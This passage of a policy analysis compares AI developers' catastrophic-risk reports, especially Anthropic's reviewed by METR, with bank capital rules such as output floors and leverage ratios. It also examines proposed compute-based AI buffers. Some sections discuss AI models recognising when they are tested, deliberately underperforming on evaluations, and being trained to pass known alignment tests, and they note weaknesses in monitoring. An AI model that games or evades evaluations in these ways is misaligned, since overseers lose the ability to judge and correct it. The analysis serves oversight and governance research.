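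Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought that Anthropic was probably right in its August report. But they gave most of the credit to the AI models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. This affects how long the rating can be relied on, because limited capability offers less reassurance with each release, whereas good safeguards might also protect against the next model.

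The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably have produced it even when the risk was higher. The Basel Committee could at least calculate how often its back-test would pass a bad risk model, but nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for Anthropic's alignment assessment.

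Some of the reviewers' doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from the internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

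METR's reviews of another section, on automated research, show more clearly how a developer can reach a sound conclusion on poor evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic's AI models had become too good at its best tests of research ability for those tests to show how far the models were from replacing researchers. The risk rating therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, as did the absence of any public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research since its release.

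The August report sets an early warning threshold, which Anthropic reaches when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI helped. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached this threshold. One of its tests measured how often an AI model could find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July AI models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

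By then METR had much better access. In October Anthropic gave six of its staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential details. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, and arguably about safety as well as commerce, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check its reasoning.

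Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should not ask for this kind of trust. They should instead publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a tough evaluator from a lenient one. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR's willingness to question the threshold in public suggests that it is not simply captive, but does not answer the last objection, since METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work there.

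### Three ways to be wrong, without a loss history

Banks' risk estimates went wrong because banks made honest mistakes, profited from optimistic estimates, and adapted their behaviour to the capital rules. An AI developer's estimates could go wrong in the same three ways.

Honest errors in risk estimates are harder to correct in AI than in banking because there is almost nothing to test the estimates against. A mortgage lender can compare its estimate with a new default rate each year. An AI developer sees only another year without a catastrophe, which is very weak evidence about the size of the risk. The chance of such a year is 99 per cent if the true annual risk is 1 per cent, and 99.9 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the outcome hardly favours one estimate over the other. Ten such years would not help much either, and by then the developer would have replaced its AI models many times.

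A developer can test the smaller claims that its estimate depends on. Anthropic can plant misbehaviour in its logs and count how often its monitoring finds it, and it can look back to see whether the safeguards it relied on were working. One such check found a failure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters meant to stop AI models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people gave feedback on the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the consequence as a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic now says that one of its February ratings for chemical and biological risk should have been "low", not "very low", because the estimate had assumed a safeguard that was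 partly switched off. As with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, the mistake was mundane, and a careful reader of the published argument could not have found it.

AI developers have at least as strong an incentive to be optimistic about risk as banks had. A low estimate of default risk let a bank hold somewhat less capital against each loan, while a low estimate of catastrophic risk can determine whether a developer may sell its main product at all. At Google DeepMind, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, employees make this decision. Under its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), staff test AI models for critical capability levels. If a model has reached one, they write a safety case, which an internal body must find adequate before general release. Cotra notes that scientists outside the companies would suffer as much as anyone from a loss of control over AI, but stand to gain much less from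 faster development.

Nobody has shown bias in AI developers' risk estimates the way researchers did for German banks. That would take something like two developers rating the same AI model when only one wanted to release it. The closest comparison is between Anthropic's and METR's assessments of automated research. They agreed about the overall risk but disagreed about whether the AI models had reached the threshold by which Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and complete logs of its critical development work. Anthropic's reading was the more convenient one for Anthropic. This is a single case, and METR stresses that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, but it fits the pattern of estimates being lowest where something depends on them.

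The last problem, behaviour that adapts to the rule, may be worse in AI than in banking. A developer knows which alignment tests it will run, and training can raise the model's scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic thinks it has not overfitted to its tests. Cotra is less sure that outsiders can tell, and Claude raises the same concern in an assessment of Anthropic's report, which Anthropic included in the report.

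A borrower also does not usually know how a bank's risk model works, whereas an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic thinks this only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment quite a bit, and much more if the AI model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that is most important to catch.

### The case for listening to developers anyway

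Much of what outsiders know about these weaknesses comes from the developer. Anthropic disclosed the failure of its filters, the evaluation with open internet access and the existence of Model 2. It also acknowledged, as a limitation of the report, that its AI models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because of these disclosures. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would disclose them all.

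Developers also have information that no outsider can match. They know how they trained a model, can inspect versions that outsiders never see, and watch it work every day. Before Model 2 went into wide internal use, Anthropic held a short review and first tried the model in places with better controls. A regulator working from a fixed list of tests would have learned less than the company did. METR's best evidence has come from inside companies that agreed to give it access, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

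Developers have also sometimes acted on their doubts. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply to a critic, which lists steps that cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Such steps are only weak evidence that a developer measures risk accurately, even though they are good evidence that it cares about risk.

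The German study suggests one reason a developer's reports might be fairly candid today. Banks' estimates were about right for loans where the estimate did not affect their capital. When Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low", no formula attached a fixed penalty to the change, the way a higher default probability raises a bank's capital requirement. If regulators used the rating in a developer's own risk report to decide what it may release, the developer would be penalized for each increase, and a review like the one that found 141,006 unnoticed cases would be harder to publish. A regulator who wants risk reports to stay informative has reason to base the binding limits on something else.

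## How can a fixed floor limit what a risk model may claim?

Regulators have three main ways to stop a bank's risk model from lowering the bank's capital requirement too far. They can inspect the model and order the bank to fix it, limit how far it can lower the requirement, or stop accepting it. European supervisors combine the first two. In March 2026, American regulators proposed to stop accepting banks' own models for credit and operational risk. The only explicit safety margin in current AI rules is in the EU's Code of Practice, and the developer decides how large it is.

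### Inspecting the risk model

When the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, it inherited risk models that national supervisors had approved under different readings of the same rules. It reviewed them between 2016 and 2021. According to the ECB's *Taming internal models* (2021), supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and reported more than 5,000 shortcomings. About a third were serious enough to affect a bank's capital requirement or how well it controlled its risks.

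The ECB sent the banks more than 250 decisions and gave most of those that had broken the rules 12 to 18 months to comply. Where capital might be too low in the meantime, the ECB usually multiplied the bank's estimate by a number it chose, or set a minimum for the estimate, until the bank had fixed the problem. These corrections applied only where inspectors had found a problem, whereas the 1996 multiplier of three applied to every bank's trading risk.

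The ECB (2021) announced at the end of the review that risk-weighted assets under the investigated risk models had risen by 12 per cent, or about €275 billion. At the 8 per cent minimum, that increase requires roughly €22 billion of extra capital. The banks' capital ratios fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, so a bank that had reported 14 per cent would now report 13.3 with the same loans and capital. Ratios fell much further at banks with severe faults in their main portfolios.

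Inspection preserves the advantages of banks' own estimates, including lower capital requirements for safer loans. But inspectors mostly find faults in data and methods, and the German evidence suggests that much of the understatement of risk can come from a bank choosing loans whose risk a sound-looking model underestimates. Arnal and Lannoo note that large unexplained differences between banks remained even after the review. The review was also the biggest project the ECB's supervisors had ever undertaken. It took five years, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

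### Limiting the saving

The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, lets a bank keep its own risk models but limits what it can gain from them:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (72.5% × the standardised figure)

The committee's example, which Arnal and Lannoo reproduce, works as follows:

| | Credit risk | Market risk | Operational risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
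| Bank's own figure | 62 | 2 | 12 | 76 |
| Standardised figure | 124 | 4 | 12 | 140 |
| 72.5% of standardised | 89.9 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 101.5 |

The bank has to use 101.5. At 8 per cent, it needs capital of 8.12, compared with 6.08 under its own figure and 11.2 under the full standardised one. The floor applies only to the total. If it applied to each type of risk separately, the bank would have to use 104.8, because it saves nothing on operational risk and could not use that to justify a bigger saving on loans.

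Once a bank is at the floor, lowering its risk estimates further does not reduce the capital it needs. The bank in the example could raise its own figure by a third without needing more capital. The German evidence suggests that banks may also estimate risk more honestly when their estimates don't affect how much capital they need.

A bank above the floor has the same incentive as before. The small bank from the start of this report had risk-weighted assets of 58 under the regulator's weights and 46 under its own. Its floor would be 42, so the rule would not affect it. It could cut its mortgage weight from 10 per cent to about 3.4 per cent before reaching the floor.

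A different problem is that a bank at the floor has an incentive to choose riskier loans. Suppose it can make either of two company loans of 100, both with a standardised weight of 100 per cent. Its own weights would be 30 per cent for the safer loan and 90 per cent for the riskier one. Either loan adds 72.5 to the floor, so both need the same capital, but the riskier loan pays more interest. Basel I's flat weights created the same distortion. The bank's own figure provides some protection if its estimates are honest, because that figure rises as the bank takes on riskier loans and eventually exceeds the floor.

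The EU is introducing the floor gradually. It started at 50 per cent in 2025, rises by five points a year to 70 per cent in 2029, and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030. The floor would have had no effect on the bank in the example in 2025, when it was 70, and very little in 2026, when it was 77.

The floor also has temporary exceptions, one of which weakens its independence. Until the end of 2032, a bank may give some companies without an external credit rating a weight of 65 per cent instead of the usual 100 in the standardised calculation, if it estimates their probability of default at no more than 0.5 per cent. The bank's own estimate therefore helps set the benchmark that is supposed to limit it. Banking groups want the exceptions extended or made permanent.

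### No longer accepting the risk model

The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once by the standardised approach and once with their own risk models, and must meet the stricter result, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of three federal bank regulators. This is roughly an output floor of 100 per cent. In March 2026 the three regulators proposed replacing both calculations with one that would no longer let these banks use their own models for credit risk or for operational risk, the risk of losses from such things as fraud and failed systems.

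For a mortgage not repaid out of rent, the bank would divide the outstanding balance by the home's value when it made the loan. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the risk weight would be 20 per cent if the balance is at most half the value, 30 per cent if it is 75 per cent of the value, and 70 per cent if it exceeds the value. The bank's own estimate of the borrower's default risk, which the Basel II formula uses, would make no difference. The charge for operational risk would depend mainly on the volume of the bank's business.

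Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the regulators' figures for the nine largest banking groups. Their risk-weighted assets for credit risk come to $4.89 trillion under the banks' own risk models, $7.24 trillion under the current standardised approach and $6.17 trillion under the proposed weights. The banks' own figure is about 68 per cent of the current standardised one, somewhat below what a 72.5 per cent floor on credit risk alone would allow. Whether to end the use of risk models is a separate decision from how strict the replacement should be, and the wider package would slightly reduce these banks' total requirements.

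The new version would also bring back the bank's own judgement in one place. A company loan would get a weight of 65 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under today's standardised approach, if the bank's internal rating system classed the company as investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default. Pension funds and others had criticised the regulators' 2023 proposal for limiting this treatment to certain companies with publicly traded securities. Under the new version, a bank would have to use the same ratings in its business decisions and validate them every year, partly by comparing them with outside information. Debevoise sees this as a way to use banks' old rating systems without explicitly feeding their estimates into the capital formula. A bank could still greatly reduce the capital required for a loan by moving a borderline company into investment grade, though making a very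 safe company look even safer would not reduce it further.

For market risk, the proposal would let banks keep their risk models, with approval for each trading desk. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes two quarterly tests. One compares a desk's estimated losses with its daily results over 250 days. The other checks whether the risk model's profits and losses resemble those from the methods the bank uses for its accounts. A desk that failed the first test would have to switch to the standardised measure immediately, and could return only after passing both. Under the 1996 rules, a bank lost its risk model only if a supervisor chose to take it away. Under the proposal, failing the accounting test would have no automatic consequence for the first three years.

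In certain circumstances, the proposal would also cap the requirement from a bank's own market risk model at the standardised amount. Arnal and Lannoo think this is the most troubling part of the design. The cap would let a bank use the smaller of the two figures, when a floor would require the larger. If a bank's model gave 60 and the standardised measure gave 50, the bank could hold capital against 50, even though the higher figure reflected a risk that the standard weights did not capture.

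Apart from the cap, it makes sense to treat trading risk and loan risk differently, because a bank can test a trading model far more often than a loan model. The same principle would suit AI. A regulator could accept a developer's estimate of how often its filters catch requests for help with weapons, because outsiders can test that repeatedly, and use fixed rules for the probability of catastrophic misalignment, which nobody can test that way. The drawback would be that fixed rules ignore much of what the developer knows, as a table of mortgage risk weights ignores whether the borrower has a steady job.

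### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Developers who sign define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decide whether each model's risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin in that decision, and may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

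The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the margin to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and to allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model could become more capable after its assessment, testers could fail to bring out everything it can do, and users could get around its safeguards. But the Code gives no number, unit or formula for the margin.

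METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the possible consequences. METR wrote it to show what compliance might look like, without endorsing the contents. One of its cyberattack tiers begins when an AI model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Under the draft, the developer applies safety margins "based on uncertainty levels". One developer might therefore act when its model could solve four-hour challenges, another might wait until seven and a half hours, and both could call their margin appropriate. A third could define the tier as sixteen-hour challenges and act at eight, which would look like a generous margin.

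The developer must describe its margins in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, so an outsider can question them. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026, including demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can disagree with a signatory. But this is closer to inspection than to a floor, because the developer still proposes the margin and the regulator has to show why it is too small.

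Anthropic discovered that it had based a risk rating on a safeguard that was partly switched off. The AI Office could borrow an idea from the ECB and require a developer in that position to assess its models as if the safeguard did not exist until someone outside the company had confirmed the repair. The developer would then have a reason to fix the fault quickly, and the size of the temporary safety margin would not depend on the developer's own estimate of how much the fault mattered.

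### Mehta's compute, testing and robustness measures

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes numerical buffers modelled on Basel III for AI models that developers use inside their own companies. Mehta thinks current rules largely miss these models. Under the proposal, three measures determine how strict the controls on a model should be.

*Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

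effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used in training, which is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach, from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

In Mehta's worked example, about 400 of a developer's staff use a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agent has many tools and a lasting memory but is not allowed to deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to an automated system that passes code on to the company's products. The point estimate is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

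The rule uses the top of each range instead, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the conservative figure puts the agent in that tier, but the point estimate would not. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative.

*Weighted red-team hours* measure how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent of the developer and has deeper access to the model:

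| Testers and their access | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Contracted outside team, can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute, can only send it requests | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires at least 1,000 counted hours of testing, so the agent has not been tested enough, even though its developer's team alone spent more than 1,000 hours testing it.

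The *alignment robustness score* measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely on a fixed set of hostile prompts and long tasks. The agent reliably refuses bad requests in simple tests but becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, so it scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

Together, these results require the developer to isolate the agent from most of its network, stop it from writing to the code system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The developer must also pay for an independent evaluation, which would add to the counted hours. Limited testing and low robustness each raise the requirements on their own, so the developer cannot make the agent look safer by testing it less.

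### Where the developer's judgement comes back in

The scheme's best feature is its treatment of missing information. A bank with thin data could choose an optimistic estimate and need less capital, but under Mehta's rule a developer that discloses less gets wider ranges, a higher score and stricter controls. The rule works only if someone outside the company sets the ranges, because a developer setting its own could make them narrow.

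The conservative score also depends on which information is missing. Mehta says the agent is in the top tier because the developer had only partly disclosed which tools it could use. But if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the boundary. Proving that reach was exactly 0.15 would lower it to 3.8 × 10²⁵. Uncertainty about reach accounts for most of the increase in the score, so the developer would do better to document where the agent's code ends up.

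Some of the facts behind autonomy and reach are observable, such as how many people use the agent and whether it can deploy code, but turning them into 0.70 or 0.15 takes judgement. The scales also move with the industry. If a rival built an AI system twice as autonomous as any before it, the agent's autonomy figures would halve and its conservative score would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, taking it out of the top tier without making it any safer. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage, but while the tier boundary stays fixed, one developer's risk-taking loosens the limits on the others. Under bank capital rules, by contrast, reckless lending by one bank does not lower the risk weight of another bank's mortgages.

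Outsiders set the weights in the red-team measure, but the developer largely controls the inputs, since it logs its own team's hours, hires the contractors and decides how much access everyone gets. The weights do at least give it a reason to grant more access. To reach 1,000, the developer in the example needs another 412 counted hours. That would take its own staff about 1,370 hours, while the national institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access and only 412 with full access. However, a developer could meet the whole minimum with about 3,300 hours from its own staff, roughly two people's work for a year. A separate minimum for outside hours would prevent that.

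The robustness score is the hardest to protect, because a developer can train a model for known tests and the model may recognise when it is being tested. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. New, secret tests run by outsiders would help prevent training for the test, but would only partly help with models recognising it. A high score should therefore count for less than a low one, because a model has little to gain from appearing erratic under pressure.

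### A proportional floor and a hard boundary

Mehta expects developers to game these measures and proposes a counterpart to the output floor. Any trained evaluator could use published tables to assign autonomy and reach, and outside auditors could check the assignments. The developer would have to disclose both its own score and the standardised one. The paper does not specify how far below the standardised score the developer's own score could be.

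Suppose a regulator borrowed Basel's 72.5 per cent floor. If the research agent's conservative score from the tables was 6.4 × 10²⁵ and the developer's own estimate was 3.15 × 10²⁵, the floor would raise the developer's figure to about 4.6 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent would still not be subject to the strictest controls, which its compute-at-risk score was supposed to trigger.

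This problem hardly arises in banking, because required capital rises smoothly with risk-weighted assets. A discount of up to 27.5 per cent on those assets lowers required capital by at most 27.5 per cent. With a tier boundary, the same discount can remove a whole set of controls. If the published boundary for the top tier is 5 × 10²⁵, an AI model with a standardised score between that and about 6.9 × 10²⁵ could avoid the tier if its developer's own estimate was low enough.

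The simplest solution is to set the minimum tier by the standardised score alone, so that a developer's own estimate can move a model up but never down. This resembles the current American rule that a bank must meet the stricter of two results. But this approach gives up the output floor's main benefit, which is that developers get some credit for having better information. A regulator could instead keep the 72.5 per cent floor and lower the boundary to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, but that would also catch models that score 4 × 10²⁵ on both the developer's estimate and the standardised tables.

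A regulator could also make the steps smaller. The largest American banks face a capital surcharge that rises in steps of half a percentage point as they become more important to the financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would cut the steps to a tenth of a point "to reduce cliff effects". It would also average some inputs over the year, because banks can temporarily shrink their figures for a single reporting date. In AI, a regulator could gradually adjust the required hours of outside testing, the monitoring or the limit on users as a model's score changed. It could also count a model's highest reach since the last assessment, so that a developer could not lower the figure by disconnecting the model for the day of the test.

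Some controls cannot be divided up like this. A developer either lets an agent write to its production code or does not, and once it has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Such decisions should depend on the standardised score alone, because a small reduction in the score could otherwise allow a large and possibly irreversible increase in risk.

All of these options depend on tables that nobody has written yet. Mehta proposes to develop them in a pilot with a single developer. Without a record of catastrophes, it is also hard to show that an AI model with a reach of 0.25 is more dangerous than one with 0.15. Of the three factors in the score, only training compute already has a natural unit. An outsider could check the raw number of operations without first agreeing on what counts as autonomy or reach.

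## What does the leverage ratio do, and is training compute its AI counterpart?

The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total exposure, with no risk weights. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* standard requires it to be at least 3 per cent at all times, so the minimum capital rises in proportion to exposure. The compute threshold, the nearest thing in AI law, measures only the size of an AI model and does not require protection in proportion to that size.

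### A bank with almost no capital

A bank might hold 50 of mortgages, to which its risk model gives a weight of 15 per cent, and 50 of government bonds with a weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are 50 × 15% = 7.5. Under a 10.5 per cent requirement (the 8 per cent minimum plus the basic buffer), it needs capital of 0.79. If it held only that much, a 1.6 per cent fall in the value of the mortgages would leave the owners with nothing. The leverage ratio requires capital of 3, whatever the weights.

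The bank's requirement is now 3 for any mortgage risk weight its own model produces from zero to 57 per cent. The gap between the leverage and risk-based requirements is slightly larger than these figures suggest, because the leverage ratio counts only Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. The equivalent risk-based requirement for Tier 1 capital is 8.5 per cent with the buffer, or 0.64 for this bank.

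The output floor would raise the requirement much less here, because regulators also give many government bonds a weight of zero. If they weighted the mortgages at 30 per cent, the floor would raise the requirement only to 1.14. The floor protects against errors in a bank's risk model, while the leverage ratio also protects against errors in the regulators' risk weights.

Total exposure is broader than the balance sheet. It includes derivatives, lending and borrowing against securities, and promises such as guarantees and undrawn credit lines. A bank generally cannot subtract the collateral it holds. According to *Basel III leverage ratio framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, many banks had built up excessive debt before the financial crisis while reporting apparently strong risk-based ratios. When they all had to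 cut back at once, their losses led to further losses.

### Did it predict which banks would fail?

In a 2012 speech, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared the risk-weighted capital ratios and leverage ratios of about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these banks, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 were not significantly different from those of the other banks, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

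Their explanation is that complicated rules have more ways to go wrong. A large bank may have to estimate several thousand default probabilities and loss rates from perhaps 20 to 30 years of data, which barely covers one crisis cycle. Estimates that fit the past closely can do badly in a crisis that looks different. A ratio with no risk weights doesn't require these estimates.

But Haldane and Madouros found the opposite among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure in this group, but the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks. They also mention that American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets.

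The economist José De Gregorio raises the second possibility in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a commentary with the same title as the speech. He argues that the leverage ratio predicted well among large banks mainly because most regulators had not yet limited it. Banks adjust to satisfy whichever ratio the rules use, which makes that ratio less informative. If regulators had limited leverage instead, the risk-weighted ratio might have been the better predictor.

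Some evidence supports this. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, studied 76 large banks and found the leverage ratio was the best single predictor overall. The risk-weighted ratio did better in North America, where regulators had limited the leverage ratio before the crisis. They note that the regions may differ in other ways.

*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examines 417 American bank failures between 2008 and 2012, all at banks subject to a leverage limit. It finds that the leverage ratio was still the better predictor of failure among the larger banks, while both ratios mattered for the smaller ones. Regulating the leverage ratio therefore doesn't seem to make it useless as a predictor. However, almost all the American banks that failed had assets below $100 billion, so Yang's larger banks are mostly smaller than the very large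 ones in the Bank of England's sample, and the two findings may apply to different kinds of bank.

Knowing how the ratios work together is more useful to a regulator than knowing which one performs best. Buckmann and colleagues looked for the thresholds that would flag a given share of the banks that later failed, with as few false alarms as possible. The leverage ratio alone did as well as a combination of three measures up to a share of about 80 per cent, but the combination did better above that. To flag 85 per cent of the failures, the leverage ratio alone needed a threshold of 5 per cent. In combination, the thresholds were 4.15 per cent for leverage, 5.52 per cent for risk-weighted capital, and 76 per cent for a measure of how stable a bank's funding is. Each threshold could be lower in combination because a bank that passed one test might fail another.

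Both leverage thresholds are well above the Basel minimum of 3 per cent. A threshold for spotting weak banks has a different purpose from a legal minimum, but the gap still makes 3 per cent look low.

### What a blunt ratio costs

A rule that treats all assets alike will require too much capital from some banks and too little from others. Migueis (2025), in *Outlining and Measuring the Benefits of Risk Sensitivity in Bank Capital Requirements*, a Federal Reserve staff note, shows this with two imaginary assets. In a severe downturn the risky one loses 10 per cent of its value and the safe one 2 per cent. Here are five banks with assets of 100 each:

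| Share in the risky asset | Loss in the downturn | Capital under a flat 6% rule | Capital under a perfect risk-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The two rules require the same total capital. Under the flat rule, the two riskiest banks fail, while the two safest hold capital they don't need. A flat rule of 10 per cent would save all five, but at a much higher cost to the safe ones.

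Migueis also calculates how high a flat requirement should be when the regulator cannot tell how risky each bank is. If the benefit of capital rises with its logarithm, multiplied by the riskiness of the bank, and the cost to society rises with the square of the capital, the best flat requirement is about 6 per cent higher than the average of the best risk-based ones.

These examples assume that a regulator can measure risk perfectly, which is the point in dispute. The objection about incentives does not need that assumption. A bank at its leverage limit, like one at the output floor, has a reason to prefer riskier assets.

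Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that banks did respond this way. They compared the 15 American banks that became subject to the Basel-style ratio with the 18 next largest, which did not. From 2014, when regulators settled the details, the average yield on the first group's securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the second group's. The banks seem to have bought riskier securities rather than just selling safe ones, and they started more than three years before the rule took effect. There was no similar shift in their loans.

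However, the banks did not become riskier overall, apparently because those closest to the limit also raised their capital ratios substantially. The rule did not clearly make them safer either. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) concludes more optimistically that extra capital should more than make up for the extra risk-taking.

The ratio can also discourage business that is useful and safe. Large banks stand ready to buy and sell US government bonds (Treasuries), which adds a lot to their total assets for a small profit on each trade. Until recently, the American banks most important to the global financial system had to meet an enhanced supplementary leverage ratio of 5 per cent or face limits on dividends and bonuses. Their deposit-taking subsidiaries needed 6 per cent to count as well capitalised.

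Regulators cut both figures in November 2025, effective April 2026. A banking group now needs 3 per cent plus half of one version of its surcharge for systemic importance. The requirement for subsidiaries is capped at 4 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). For a group with a surcharge of 2 per cent, the requirement falls from 5 to 4 per cent, so the capital it needs for $1 billion of Treasuries falls from $50 million to $40 million. The risk-based rules require no capital for the credit risk of those Treasuries.

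The staff memo behind the change, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the change lowers required capital for the groups by $13 billion, or less than 2 per cent. Required capital at their subsidiaries falls by $219 billion, but almost all of that capital has to stay somewhere within the groups. Critics told the regulators that the change would weaken the banks and would not help the Treasury market. The staff concede that banks may take on more debt to hold assets whose risks the weights don't capture, including bonds with a weight of zero that "may not be entirely risk-free".

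The regulators argue that a leverage ratio works best as a backstop, below the risk-based requirement in normal times. That is reasonable, but it makes the ratio's value hard to see, since a backstop helps only when the risk weights turn out to be wrong. The regulators also chose to lower the requirement for every asset rather than leave Treasuries out of total exposure. This kept the measure free of judgements about which assets are safe, and it seems the better way to loosen a rule of this kind.

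### Compute thresholds in law

Three laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties:

| Law | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the AI model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
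| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Broadly similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. A 2023 US executive order also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

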